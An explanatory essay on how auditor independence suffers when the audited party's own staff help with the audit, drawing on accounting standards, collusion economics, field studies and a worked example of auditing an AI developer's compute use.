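# Independence of audits when the audited party supplies the staff

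## What does it mean for the audited party to supply audit staff?

An audit is an examination of an organisation's records or conduct by someone outside the activity in question, so that other people can rely on the result. Company accounts are the most familiar example, but safety regulators, certification bodies and arms inspectors do similar work. Most of them need help from the organisation's own staff, who know the site and are allowed to use equipment that the auditors may not touch. The staff unlock the doors, run the machines, fetch the files and sometimes do part of the checking themselves.

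Auditor independence is freedom from influences that would bias the auditor's verdict. It is why people prefer an auditor's word to the organisation's own. An auditor who relies on the organisation's employees may lose some of that independence, and how much depends on what the employees do.

### Three parties and three tasks

IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for checks on matters other than past financial statements, distinguishes three roles: the practitioner (the auditor), who does the checking; the responsible party (the audited party), who answers for what is checked; and the intended users, who rely on the report. ICAEW's *The five elements*, a guidance page from an institute of chartered accountants, adds that at least one user must be someone other than the responsible party, so an inspection that only the inspected company reads is closer to consultancy.

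*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine American auditing regimes to work out who should audit advanced AI. It divides an audit into three tasks: developing the methods and rules, collecting evidence, and judging that evidence. The first task includes setting the scope, which means deciding which sites, months and questions the audit covers. Different people often do different tasks. In the cybersecurity audits of American nuclear plants, for example, public bodies judge the evidence but share the job of collecting it with the plants' internal auditors. The paper describes who does each task but does not measure how well the audits worked, so the nuclear case is evidence only that shared collection is an established practice.

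Auditing normally involves the audited party. In what the IAASB calls an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor, typically the company, makes the measurement, and the auditor then checks it. A company therefore supplies audit staff only when its employees ("host staff") help check the books, not when they keep them.

### Independence, and what threatens it

Many national accounting professions follow the ethics code written by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants. The current edition, IESBA (2025), divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind is the ability to reach a conclusion without influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered.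 This hypothetical third party need not be an accountant, but would weigh the facts that the auditor knew or could reasonably have known.

Auditors are expected both to be independent and to appear so, because outsiders cannot observe an auditor's state of mind, and even an honest auditor is of little use to people who don't believe the report. The *Staff Report on Auditor Independence* (1994), from the SEC, the American securities regulator, links investors' confidence to their perception that auditors have no interests that they share with their clients or that conflict with them. The rules therefore cover circumstances that outsiders can see. Under an American regulation of July 1933, accountants did not count as independent of a company if they were connected to it as an officer, agent or employee. In 1936, in the case of Cornucopia Gold Mines, the SEC found that an accounting firm was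 not independent. Among other ties, the person in charge of the audit had also become the company's comptroller, its chief accounting officer, and owned its shares.

The audited party's staff fail the employment test regardless of what work they do. How much they may do for an auditor who passes the test remains an open question.

IESBA lists five kinds of threat to an accountant's judgement, and three of them are especially useful for thinking about host staff:

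- A self-review threat is the risk that people will go easy on work that they or their colleagues produced. An engineer wrote the script that labels each computing job, and the auditor asks the same engineer whether the labels are right.
- A familiarity threat comes from a long or close relationship, which can make an auditor too sympathetic or too ready to accept what the client has done. An inspector on her sixth annual visit takes the site manager's word about a missing log, because he has always been straight with her.
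- An intimidation threat comes from pressure, real or perceived. A technician counts more chips than his director declared, and the director decides his bonus.

The code fits host staff awkwardly because it protects the accountant's judgement, and the engineer and the technician in these examples are not auditors. A host employee's bias reaches the auditor through the evidence, so an auditor with a perfectly independent mind can still sign off a false count. The code's remedies are also hard to apply. IESBA tells accountants to eliminate the circumstance that creates a threat, apply safeguards until the threat is acceptable, or turn the work down. With host staff, the circumstance is their employment, which the auditor cannot eliminate while keeping their help. The auditor can only apply safeguards or do the step without them.

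### Why AI developers are a hard case

Compute is the processing that AI chips do. Its basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. A coarser unit is the chip-hour, one chip running for one hour. A workload is a job that the chips run, such as training a model or answering users' questions.

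Compute audits are hard to staff without the developers, who hold the chips and the logs of what the chips did, and employ most of the people who can read those logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of outside audits for the leading AI companies, in which auditors would see how a company allocates its compute and interview its staff. It sets out four assurance levels, based on how much the auditor takes on trust. Auditors rely more on information from the company at the lower levels, and can rule out materially significant deception at the highest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues judge that the upper two levels are not yet feasible. Hiring outside experts only partly solves the staffing problem, because there are few of them and many hold shares in AI companies. Stein and colleagues expect that developers might support the collection of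 evidence in every type of AI audit, and they raise the possibility of a joint team that includes senior people from the developer for the most sensitive model tests.

### One inspection, four degrees of help

"Help from the audited party" covers too much to judge in one go. An imaginary inspection makes the differences easier to see.

Suppose a developer runs one data centre with 10,000 AI chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in ordinary use. Over a 30-day month, the site can deliver 7.2 million chip-hours, or about 10^25 FLOP. The developer declares that it spent 4.5 million chip-hours answering users and 2.2 million training named models, and that the remaining half a million went to idle time and repairs. An outside inspector has to find out whether the developer left out a training run. Reconciling the compute a site could have delivered with the declared workloads is called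 compute accounting. The inspector plans to count the chips, pull the logs of the scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to chips), check what a few hundred randomly chosen jobs were, and interview some engineers. To conceal a run of a million chip-hours, the developer would have to label it falsely or use chips it hadn't declared.

In the mildest case, the company supplies only an escort, who walks with the inspector and sits in on her interviews. She still controls every step of the audit, counting the racks, searching the logs and drawing the sample herself, but she loses her privacy. The company learns which halls she has visited and which jobs caught her attention, and it can use that knowledge while she is still in the building. She also doesn't hear what engineers would tell her only in private.

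Auditing standards treat escorts as normal. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), a draft from the International Organization for Standardization, describes "guides" whom the audited party appoints and who act at the auditor's request. They arrange access, see that visitors respect safety and confidentiality rules, and witness the audit on the audited party's behalf. They must not influence or interfere with the audit. But the same list has guides helping the auditors to identify people to interview and, when needed, to collect information, and both of those go beyond presence. An inspector who asks her guide whom she should talk to has let the company into her sample. The draft is also oddly lopsided about enforcement: where non-interference is in doubt, it gives the audit team leader a right to exclude observers from certain activities, and does not mention guides.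 (ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the final edition, keeps a clause on guides and observers.)

Now suppose the site's security rules forbid outsiders to log in, so a company engineer types the inspector's queries while she watches the screen. This is an example of operation, in which host staff run the equipment, the queries or the sampling tools, but the auditor still decides what to ask. The inspector can no longer see how the answer to her query is produced. The query may have run on a copy of the log instead of the live one, or the site may have a second scheduler that the command does not reach. The answer could therefore omit a million chip-hours even if nobody lied and the engineer ran exactly the query she dictated.

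Financial auditing has a general rule about this loss. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States, ranks evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence she obtains indirectly. Under an amendment explained in PCAOB (2025), an auditor who receives electronic information from an external source through the company should also evaluate whether it is reliable. In the data centre, the electricity supplier's meter readings would be a good independent check on how hard the chips had worked, but a weaker one if they arrived as a spreadsheet from the developer's finance team.

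Time runs short, so the inspector has company technicians count the chips in most of the halls, using her form, and sort the sampled jobs into "training" and "answering users" by her written criteria. This is assistance, in which host staff perform audit steps under the auditor's direction. (Accounting standards call it "direct assistance" when the helpers are the client's internal auditors, and have special rules for it.) The technicians now make the small judgements. Some jobs will fit neither category neatly, and a technician decides where each one goes, but the tally she receives doesn't show which jobs were unclear. She can redo a few of the classifications, but for any hall she never enters, she has only the technicians' count.

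Client staff who assist with an audit also may not be bound by the auditors' ethics rules. IAASB assumes that members of the engagement team follow the accountants' ethics code or rules at least as demanding. It defines the team as the audit firm's partners and staff, plus individuals whom the firm or its network engages to perform procedures. Under that definition, a technician who stays on the client's payroll is outside the team even while doing the team's work.

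The last degree is delegation. The developer's compliance department plans the visit, counts the chips, draws the sample, holds the interviews and writes the file. The inspector's agency sets the rules, reads the file and accepts it or sends it back. Of the three audit tasks, the agency keeps most of the scope and the final judgement but none of the evidence collection. It is especially likely to miss problems in whatever nobody examined, because a file with no irregularities can look the same whether the site was clean or the search was careless. The visit also cannot be a surprise, because the developer's own staff carry it out. Brundage and colleagues hold that a company's internal audit function, on its own, is not independent enough to give credible assurance, even where it has some distance from the product teams.

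Each degree leaves the auditor with less control than the one before, but does not always do more harm. An escort who listens while an engineer is deciding whether to mention a hidden training run may do more damage than a technician who operates a chip counter that the inspector brought and tested herself. A single inspection can also mix the degrees, with an escort in the interviews, an operator at the terminal and assistants in the halls, so it makes more sense to assess each step than to give the whole audit one label.

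### Payment and long stays are different problems

Two other worries about auditors often get mixed up with this one.

The audited party may choose and pay the auditor. IAASB defines the "engaging party", which hires the auditor, separately from the responsible party, and ISO likewise separates the "audit client" from the "auditee", though one organisation can be both. The risk comes from the auditor's own incentives. Brundage and colleagues want payment never to depend on the result, but they doubt this is enough because an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on a favourable finding. They call for payment models that end the auditor's direct financial dependence on the audited party, with progress by the end of 2026.

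Who pays for an audit is a separate issue from who supplies its staff. A government inspector on a public salary can depend completely on the company's engineer, and an auditor paid by the company can bring her own people and instruments and need its staff for little more than access to the site. A levy on the industry or a public budget changes who pays but does not address dependence on the company's staff. That calls for a test of the evidence they handled, such as a back-check, which is a second, independent measurement of something the audit has already measured.

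A separate worry is the familiarity threat: an auditor's own employees may lose their impartiality after months of working alongside the host's staff. Rotating the auditors is an obvious remedy, but it would be a poor remedy for dependence on host staff, because a newcomer knows the site less well and needs more help. Embedded evaluators, who are employed by an outside organisation but work inside an AI company with some of the access its own staff have, are exposed to the familiarity threat by design. They may need less help with queries if their access lets them run the queries themselves. If it doesn't, they still have to ask the developer's engineer, and the audit faces both familiarity and dependence.

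## How can the audited party's staff change what an audit finds?

An audit can fail to expose a breach because the auditor never came across it, or because she found it and left it out of her report. In 1981 Linda DeAngelo, an American accounting scholar, put both possibilities into one definition of audit quality: the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will discover a breach in the client's accounting system and also report it. This is the product of two chances:

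audit quality = chance of detecting a breach × chance of reporting it once detected

An auditor who detects 80% of breaches and reports half of those reports 40% of all breaches, the same as one who detects 40% and reports them all. DeAngelo used "independence" to mean only the chance that an auditor reports a breach she has detected, as Ojo (2013) recounts in *Sarbanes Oxley, Non Audit Services and the Mandatory Rotation of Audit Firms*. The audited party's staff do much of their damage by making the auditor less likely to detect breaches, which this definition doesn't cover.

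### Detection and reporting at each degree of help

In the imaginary data-centre inspection, the escort mainly affects detection, because there are things engineers won't mention in front of him. He could also affect reporting if the inspector softens her findings because she likes him or wants to avoid an argument, but only after she has found something. The engineer who types her queries affects only detection, because the inspector can't report a job that never appears on the screen.

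When the audited party's technicians help sort the jobs, the inspector can report a mislabelled job only if a technician notices it and tells her. If the technicians notice 90% of the mislabelled jobs they sort and tell the inspector about 70% of those, the audit can expose at most 63% of them, however honest the inspector is. If she delegates the whole inspection, all of its findings depend on what the staff notice and tell her.

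Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, similarly distinguish two corrupt bargains. In one, the person under supervision pays the supervisor not to look. In the other, the supervisor looks and then misrepresents what he saw. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, because a technician who skips the back row of chips hands in the same tally as one who counts it but leaves it off the form.

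### Twenty records out of a thousand

The choice of sample affects what an inspector finds. Suppose the developer holds 1,000 job records, 50 of which break the rule being checked, and the inspector recognises every violation she sees. If she draws twenty records at random, each has a 95% chance of being clean, so the chance that all twenty are clean is 0.95^20, or about 36%. She therefore has about a 64% chance of catching at least one violation.

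Suppose that company staff draw the twenty records and swap nine in ten of the bad ones for clean ones. Each record that reaches the auditor then has only a 0.5% chance of being bad, and her chance of catching anything falls to 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%. She would need about 205 records doctored at that rate to get back to her original 64%. Drawing just five records herself would give her about a 23% chance, which is better than she gets from the staff's twenty.

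The swap also makes a clean report less informative. Suppose a reader thought, before the audit, that there was a 20% chance of a breach this size. After a clean report on the inspector's own twenty records, Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence) gives (0.2 × 0.36) / (0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8), or about 8%. If the reader knew that staff had doctored the sample, the same calculation would lower the probability only to about 18%.

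| Records the inspector sees | Chance of catching a violation | Chance of a breach after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 20 that she drew | 64% | 8% |
| 20 that staff drew and doctored | 10% | 18% |
| 5 that she drew | 23% | 16% |
| 20 doctored, plus 5 that she drew | 30% | 15% |

In practice, the reader cannot tell the two clean reports apart. An engineer can also make the swap by accident, producing the same numbers by pulling the twenty from a convenient archive without knowing that it leaves out most of the jobs in question.

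In this example, a second inspector who wants to check the staff's work has to draw a new sample from the full thousand records. If she re-examined only the twenty the staff supplied, she would find them all in order, because they are genuine records of genuine jobs. Even with a new sample, one audit proves little about the staff, since an honest draw of twenty comes up clean 36% of the time. The evidence builds up over repeated audits if the staff's samples keep coming up clean and the inspector's do not.

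### Why a helper might side with the company

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper published as a journal article in 1986, contributed much to the economic theory of collusion between supervisors and the people they supervise. Its model has three parties: a principal, who wants work done; an agent, who does it; and a supervisor, who watches the agent and reports to the principal. The principal cannot see how hard the agent works. The supervisor has better information and can misreport it. The model assumes that he cares only about his income.

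In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. A production engineer inspects a fixed number of the parts and reports how many are bad, while the employer can see only that the parts arrived. If the employer can also see every payment between the two men, he can solve the problem easily by paying the engineer a flat wage, so that lying earns the engineer nothing, and docking the worker's pay for reported faults.

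In this example, an employer hires an engineer to report on a worker, and the worker can secretly pay the engineer. Each reported fault costs the worker money, so he gains by sharing some of that money with an engineer who leaves the faults out. Tying the engineer's pay to his report does not solve the problem, because the two will choose whichever report brings them the most money in total and split it. The engineer is then useless to the employer, who does better not to hire him.

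Tirole says the case is extreme. It depends on the employer seeing only delivery. If the employer can also observe an outcome that tracks the true quality of the parts, he can tie the engineer's pay to it, which gives the engineer a reason to press the worker. This is an argument for auditors getting at least one measurement that the company's staff never handle.

The secret rewards are usually favours, because cash would be easy to trace. A foreman who covers for his workers gets a quieter workshop, and a defence contractor can offer a job to the official who used to oversee it. Such bargains last when the same people deal with each other for years. The agent also knows what the supervisor saw, so he can tell whether the supervisor kept his side of the bargain. Tirole therefore expects less collusion from outsiders on short assignments, such as consultants, but he notes that they are expensive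 and often have limited access to information. His evidence that supervisors behave this way is less developed than his model. Much of it is what he calls casual empiricism, along with case studies such as the sociologist Michel Crozier's, in which foremen in French state organisations sided with their workers.

Host staff are less independent than the supervisor in Tirole's model, who at least starts out being paid by the principal. The audited company already pays its technicians' salaries, so it doesn't need to bribe them.

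The model is also too pessimistic about the staff in assuming that none of them are honest. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, assume that only some auditors are honest and that the principal cannot tell which. To deter every bribe, the principal has to reward all of them for refusing, including those who would have refused anyway. It can then be cheaper to tolerate some collusion. A regulator who expects most technicians to be honest might likewise accept their help and tolerate an occasional bad count, provided that a bad count would not be catastrophic.

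### Cheap helpers and expensive checkers

The same two economists had earlier studied an arrangement very close to the use of host staff. In Kofman and Lawarree (1993), *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, shareholders rely on auditors' reports to decide how to reward a manager who knows more about the business than they do. They can use internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, or pay for external auditors, who never collude. Under the best contract, shareholders may leave the routine auditing to the internal auditors and send in an external one at random.

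Applied to an inspection, this would let company technicians do most of the counting while outsiders repeat part of it without warning. In the model, however, auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose. Harsher punishment also has a drawback, because a manager who faces a bigger penalty will offer a bigger bribe.

A rough calculation, much simpler than the model, shows why this matters for host staff. Suppose a company faces a $10 million fine for a hidden training run, and a technician can conceal it. Outsiders repeat 20% of counts, and a repeat count always exposes the concealment, so the cover-up saves the company $8 million on average. If the technician would lose a job she values at $200,000, her expected loss is $40,000, and the company could compensate her 200 times over. Threatening to fire her therefore achieves very little. For she and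 the company together to lose money on average from the cover-up, the penalty for concealment, on top of the original fine, has to exceed $40 million. Doubling the fine for the hidden run without raising the penalty for concealment makes hiding it more attractive.

Penalties also have limits. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) study a principal who cannot commit in advance to carrying out audits. They find that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless, and even very stiff sanctions on fraud may not make it worthwhile to use him. They conclude that this creates a demand for independent external auditors. The 1993 model assumes that the external auditor is incorruptible, but real inspectors can be corrupted, so the value of random checks depends on the inspectors' honesty.

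### Back-checks in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field test of back-checks combined with several other reforms. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where a 1996 court order required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. The auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent their readings to the regulator.

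Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their certificates if they filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid them. In the study, plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped measurements and made up the readings.

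The trial covered 473 plants over two years. A random 240 stayed under the old system. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers also used these repeat readings to tie pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

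Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants within the legal limit and 73% in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found 59% over the limit and 19% in the band. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

The reforms cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread), with the reductions concentrated among the dirtiest plants, which faced the most severe penalties. Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings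 still fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

Because the reforms were introduced together, the trial cannot show how much the back-checks achieved alone. Two findings offer some evidence, though neither comes from random assignment. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. Firms that had recently had a back-check at an old-system plant also became more accurate at such plants, perhaps because they realised they could be checked there. Duflo and colleagues treat this second finding as tentative.

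The design of the back-checks is worth copying. The colleges' staff measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant as the auditor had, using the same methods, typically about ten days later. They never audited these plants. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check, but the visits were unannounced. Because pollution varies from day to day, a single mismatch proves little, so the researchers scored each auditor on an average over several pollutants. They warn that, over a longer period, back-checkers might start colluding with auditors.

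Under both systems, auditors booked their visits in advance, so a plant's staff could run the filters harder on the day of the visit. The reforms gave auditors a reason to report their readings honestly, but the plant could still influence the readings themselves.

### Factory audits, and firms that audit themselves

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied audits that large brands use to check whether their suppliers meet the labour standards they require. They used one big auditing firm's records of nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, when all its members were men, and when the supplier paid for the audit.

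The study analyzed existing records rather than running an experiment, and it counted reported violations, which may differ from actual violations. A low count might reflect a better factory. Still, the pattern for returning auditors fits both halves of DeAngelo's definition. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors tend to look where they looked before, which lowers detection, and that they grow close to the managers, which can lower reporting. The finding on experience suggests instead that it helps to know what to look for. The auditors' managers told the researchers that experience teaches tricks, such as how to tell that a factory employs children when none are there on the day of the audit.

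Neither study varied who supplied the audit staff. Duflo and colleagues changed who chose and paid the auditor and how closely someone checked the work. Short and colleagues compared payment arrangements and the make-up of teams that the auditing firm supplied. The direction of the effect also applies to staff supplied by the audited party, because auditors who depended on the plant for their next contract skewed their findings even under strict formal rules, and a technician depends on her employer for much more than one contract. However, an auditor who wants repeat business and an employee who wants to keep her job may respond quite differently to a back-check, so the 80% improvement is not a reliable estimate for host staff.

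A smaller but more relevant field experiment, run by Norway's environmental regulator, compared firms' audits of themselves with on-site audits (Telle 2013, *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*). The on-site audits detected more violations. This bears on delegating audit work to the audited party's staff, though a self-audit may lack the outside review that delegated work would get. Firms may have concealed violations they saw, or they may have missed things that a trained inspector would notice. Telle wrote of "evasive reporting" in the 2012 discussion paper but of "under-reporting" in the journal version, which leaves more room for honest mistakes.

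### What the auditor loses by working alone

Host staff can raise the chance of detection as well as lower it, because they know the systems. This gives auditors a reason to accept their help even when they could manage without it. An outsider may look at a mislabelled job and see nothing wrong, because she doesn't know that this team never runs jobs of that length, or that a certain project code went out of use in the spring.

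The literature on financial audits offers some support for the idea that inside knowledge helps auditors. Ojo argues that accountants who have worked in a client's internal audit function understand its controls better, and so need less effort to assess them. Her argument concerns outside auditors who take on internal work, so it supports the value of inside knowledge more than the use of the client's own staff. Duflo and colleagues concede that it may be better to assign auditors for longer than a year when a client's books take a long time to learn.

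Suppose that the inspector in the sampling example, working alone, recognises only three in ten of the violations she looks at. Her chance of catching at least one in the twenty records she picks herself falls from 64% to 26%. With an honest engineer to explain the records, she recognises nine in ten, and the chance rises to 60%. If the engineer also draws the sample and swaps out nine in ten of the bad records, the chance drops to 9%.

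On these invented figures, if she had to take all of the engineer's help or none, she should take it unless she thought the chance of doctoring was about two in three or higher. That threshold is surprisingly high, but it applies to the chance of doctoring at a company that has a breach to hide. An inspector who has always found the staff helpful at well-run sites has learned little about what they would do at a badly run one.

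She can also split the work by drawing the twenty records herself and having the engineer only explain them. She keeps most of the benefit of his knowledge, and he can't swap any records. He may still persuade her that a violation isn't one, but the record stays in her file, where a colleague who knows the system can reread it. That check would be impossible if staff had removed the record before she saw it. Financial auditors face the same choice with a client's internal auditors, and their standards set out which tasks to hand over and which to keep.

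## When may financial auditors use the client's own staff?

Financial auditors depend on the client's employees in two settings. When a company counts its stock, its employees do the counting and the auditor watches. Accountants settled on this arrangement after a fraud in the 1930s. When the auditor tests the accounts, some countries also let her use the company's internal auditors, employees who check the rest of the company, to carry out some of her tests. Accountants still disagree about this practice.

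### McKesson and Robbins and the stock count

The president of McKesson and Robbins, an American drug company, called himself F. Donald Coster but was really Philip Musica, a convicted swindler. Two of his brothers worked for the company under false names, and a third ran a sham sales agency. Together they faked a trade in crude drugs. On paper, the company bought from five Canadian suppliers, which kept the goods in their own warehouses until customers wanted them.

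The auditors, Price Waterhouse, compared the purchases with the company's paperwork and accepted certificates vouching for the stock. They did not inspect the stock, and professional practice at the time did not require them to. The fraud came to light in December 1938. According to the SEC's 1940 report, about $19 million of the company's $87 million in declared assets was fictitious, including roughly $10 million of stock. The documents agreed with one another because the same few people had produced them all, so checking more documents would probably not have helped. In 1939 the American profession made it normal procedure for auditors to attend the stock count and to write directly to customers to confirm what they owed.

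The American rule, PCAOB's *AS 2510*, still follows that pattern. When a company works out its stock by counting it, the auditor must ordinarily be present. She watches, tests and asks questions to satisfy herself that the counting method works and to decide how far to trust the company's figures. If she is not satisfied, testing the accounting records alone is not enough, and she must make or observe some counts. An auditor who gives an opinion without observing the stock has the burden of justifying that opinion.

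Under the international standard, ISA 501, the auditor similarly attends the count, inspects the stock and makes her own test counts. She picks items from the company's count sheets and looks for them on the shelves, which exposes stock that doesn't exist. She also picks items from the shelves and looks for them on the sheets, which exposes stock the company has left out. Musica's fraud involved stock that didn't exist. A developer hiding a training run would want to leave chips off its list, so an inspector should start with the chips in the racks and check them against the list.

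Attending the count doesn't help much if the goods are somewhere else, as Musica's supposedly were. For stock in an outside warehouse, the PCAOB ordinarily requires the auditor to get written confirmation directly from the warehouse. A sham supplier would readily have signed such a letter. But if the goods are a significant share of the company's assets, the auditor should also take a further step, such as testing how the company vets the warehouse or observing a count there.

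When the client's staff count stock, they are producing the company's own figure, not doing audit work. The PCAOB even allows a company to count only a statistical sample of its stock, if the auditor is satisfied that the sampling plan is valid and that the company applied it properly. These requirements are among the oldest in the American standards. PCAOB staff have been developing a proposal to revise them because companies now manage stock differently and both companies and auditors use more technology.

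### Direct assistance under ISA 610

Auditors come closer to using the client's staff as colleagues when they call on its internal auditors. IAASB's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013) sets the international rules for two ways of doing this. The external auditor can use work the internal auditors have already done for the company in place of some of her own tests, or she can have them help with her tests, which is called direct assistance. In both cases she alone is responsible for the audit opinion. IAASB accepts that internal auditors lack the independence from the company that she must have, and the rest of the standard is largely conditions to compensate for this.

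Most employees cannot give direct assistance. The IAASB reserves it for internal auditors, and considers that operational or managerial duties would ordinarily threaten a person's objectivity enough to keep them out of that category. A warehouse manager who checks the shelves every Friday is running one of the company's controls. The auditor can test that control but can't count the manager's checks as audit work. In the data-centre inspection imagined earlier, the same rule would exclude the engineer who runs the scheduler and the technicians who look after the chips. The developer's internal auditors might qualify, though they would probably know less about the machines.

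The external auditor first checks that national law allows direct assistance. She then assesses the people who would help her. She has to ask them about interests and relationships that might bias them, such as a relative in the department under test or an unusual financial stake in the company. She also considers whom they report to. Internal auditors who report to the board, with the board overseeing decisions about their employment, are better placed to be objective than those who report to management. She can't use anyone who lacks the skill for the work or whose objectivity is under significant threat.

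The IAASB does not include ordinary pay in its list of financial interests that raise concern. It has little choice, because no employee could pass the assessment otherwise. The assessment therefore screens out people with special ties to the company but does not address the influence of a salary.

Someone who passes still may not do everything. ISA 610 excludes direct assistance with:

- tests that involve significant judgements, such as whether the auditors have done enough testing or whether an important estimate in the accounts is reasonable;
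- tests in areas with a higher risk of misstatement, if they call for more than limited judgement;
- work that the internal auditors have been involved in and have reported, or will report, to the company's management or board, because of the self-review threat;
- decisions about how far to rely on the internal auditors themselves.

The IAASB illustrates the first two limits with money that customers owe. Suppose the auditor suspects that a company is overvaluing its unpaid invoices. An internal auditor can check that the company has sorted the invoices correctly by age, because each invoice is dated and anyone can repeat the check. But the internal auditor can't decide whether the company has set aside enough for the invoices that customers will never pay.

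The auditor also shouldn't involve the company's employee in her team's discussion of fraud risks or in choosing unannounced tests, because he would learn where she was going to look. He shouldn't handle confirmation requests either, the letters to customers or banks that the profession made routine after the McKesson and Robbins fraud. He may help gather the information she needs when a reply doesn't match the company's books.

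Before the work starts, the auditor gets two written agreements. In one, the company promises to let the internal auditors follow her instructions and not to intervene in what they do for her. In the other, the internal auditors promise to keep confidential whatever she specifies and to tell her about any threat to their objectivity. ISA 610 sets no penalty for breaking either promise. She also tells the company's board how much direct assistance she plans to use and agrees with the board that the amount isn't excessive.

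The external auditor supervises the internal auditors more closely than she would her own staff. When she reviews their work, she must check some of it against the underlying evidence. The audit file must contain their working papers and a record of who reviewed them, when, and how thoroughly.

How well this works depends on how much of the work the external auditor rechecks, and the IAASB sets no minimum. Suppose an internal auditor tests 200 invoices and passes ten that he should have failed. If the external auditor rechecks 20 of the 200 at random, she has about a 66% chance of picking at least one of the ten. If he wrongly passes only one, her chance falls to 10%. Partial rechecking will therefore often expose a helper who is careless or habitually dishonest, but it will probably miss one who lies once about something important. That is a good reason not to use helpers for the riskiest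 tests at all, which ISA 610 largely rules out.

The rules require the external auditor to redo some of the work that internal auditors have already done, either by examining the same items again or, where that isn't possible, by examining similar items that the internal auditors never looked at. IAASB treats the second method as the fallback. This is a subtler weakness in the rules, because the second method is better at detecting a doctored sample, as the earlier sampling example showed.

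### Countries that allow it and countries that ban it

ISA 610 leaves countries free to forbid direct assistance, and some do.

In the United States, AS 2605 in *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (PCAOB) lets the auditor ask internal auditors for direct assistance with any procedure that the standards don't require her to perform herself. She must, for example, choose which items to confirm by letter, send the requests and receive the replies herself. She assesses the helpers' competence and objectivity, and supervises, reviews and tests their work "to the extent appropriate in the circumstances." The provision is one paragraph long and, unlike the IAASB's, doesn't require written agreements or list forbidden work. The PCAOB separately limits how far internal auditors' work can replace the auditor's own where the risk of misstatement is high or the evidence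 calls for subjective evaluation.

AS 2605 has also stayed largely unchanged since the PCAOB adopted it in 2003, according to IIA (2026), a letter to the board from an international body for internal auditors. When the letter was written, in August 2026, the board had not named the use of internal auditors among the topics it might focus on next. IIA wants the board to judge internal auditors against IIA's own professional standards and to recognise the certification that IIA awards as a sign of competence. It has an interest in both changes. In practice, the American and international rules may differ less than their wording, because some of the largest audit firms base parts of their methods on the international standards.

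The UK's version of ISA 610 bans direct assistance. The Chartered IIA, the professional body for internal auditors in the UK and Ireland, supports the ban. Its position paper *Internal audit's relationship with external audit* (2020, reviewed 2023) argues that the ban helps to eliminate conflicts of interest and protects the independence of both internal and external auditors. Internal auditors sometimes have to form a view of the external auditors' work, which would be awkward if they had done some of it. External auditors may still read internal audit reports and use them as evidence, as long as they don't rely on them absolutely.

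Internal and external auditors have had less to do with each other since the ban came in, according to the Chartered IIA, and this seems to be a side effect of it. Sir Donald Brydon, who reviewed the quality of British auditing in 2019, reported often hearing that external auditors made little use of internal auditors' work because the UK standard was complex to follow. He suggested reviewing the standard to encourage greater, but still appropriate, use of internal audit. His complaint was about the help that remains legal, so the Chartered IIA can consistently support both the ban and the review. Auditors who struggle to tell the permitted uses of internal audit from the forbidden one may decide it is safest to avoid them all.

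Australia also banned direct assistance. AUASB (2013), the country's auditing standards board, removed the paragraphs on it from its version of ISA 610 "to preserve auditor independence." It extended the ban to audits of a group's overseas parts, so that a firm can't avoid it by having the testing done abroad.

By contrast, South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, decided in 2014 to permit direct assistance under ISA 610's conditions, and warned firms that its inspectors would check compliance. This means a body outside both the company and the audit firm enforces the safeguards. Under ISA 610 alone, the external auditor judges whether she has supervised enough.

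### What lower fees can show

One argument for using internal auditors is that it saves money. The IIA argues that clearer rules would reduce duplicated work and lower companies' costs. External auditors have a good deal of work to reuse. The IIA cites a 2025 study released by KPMG in which most respondents spent over 60% of their internal audit hours on complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on financial reporting. Abbott, Parker and Peters linked help from internal auditors to lower audit fees in *Audit Fee Reductions from Internal Audit-Provided Assistance* (2012).

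The difficulty is that auditors don't assign these tasks at random. If they follow ISA 610, they use internal auditors who are competent and objective, and only where the risk of misstatement is low. Companies that meet these conditions are cheap to audit even without the internal auditors' help.

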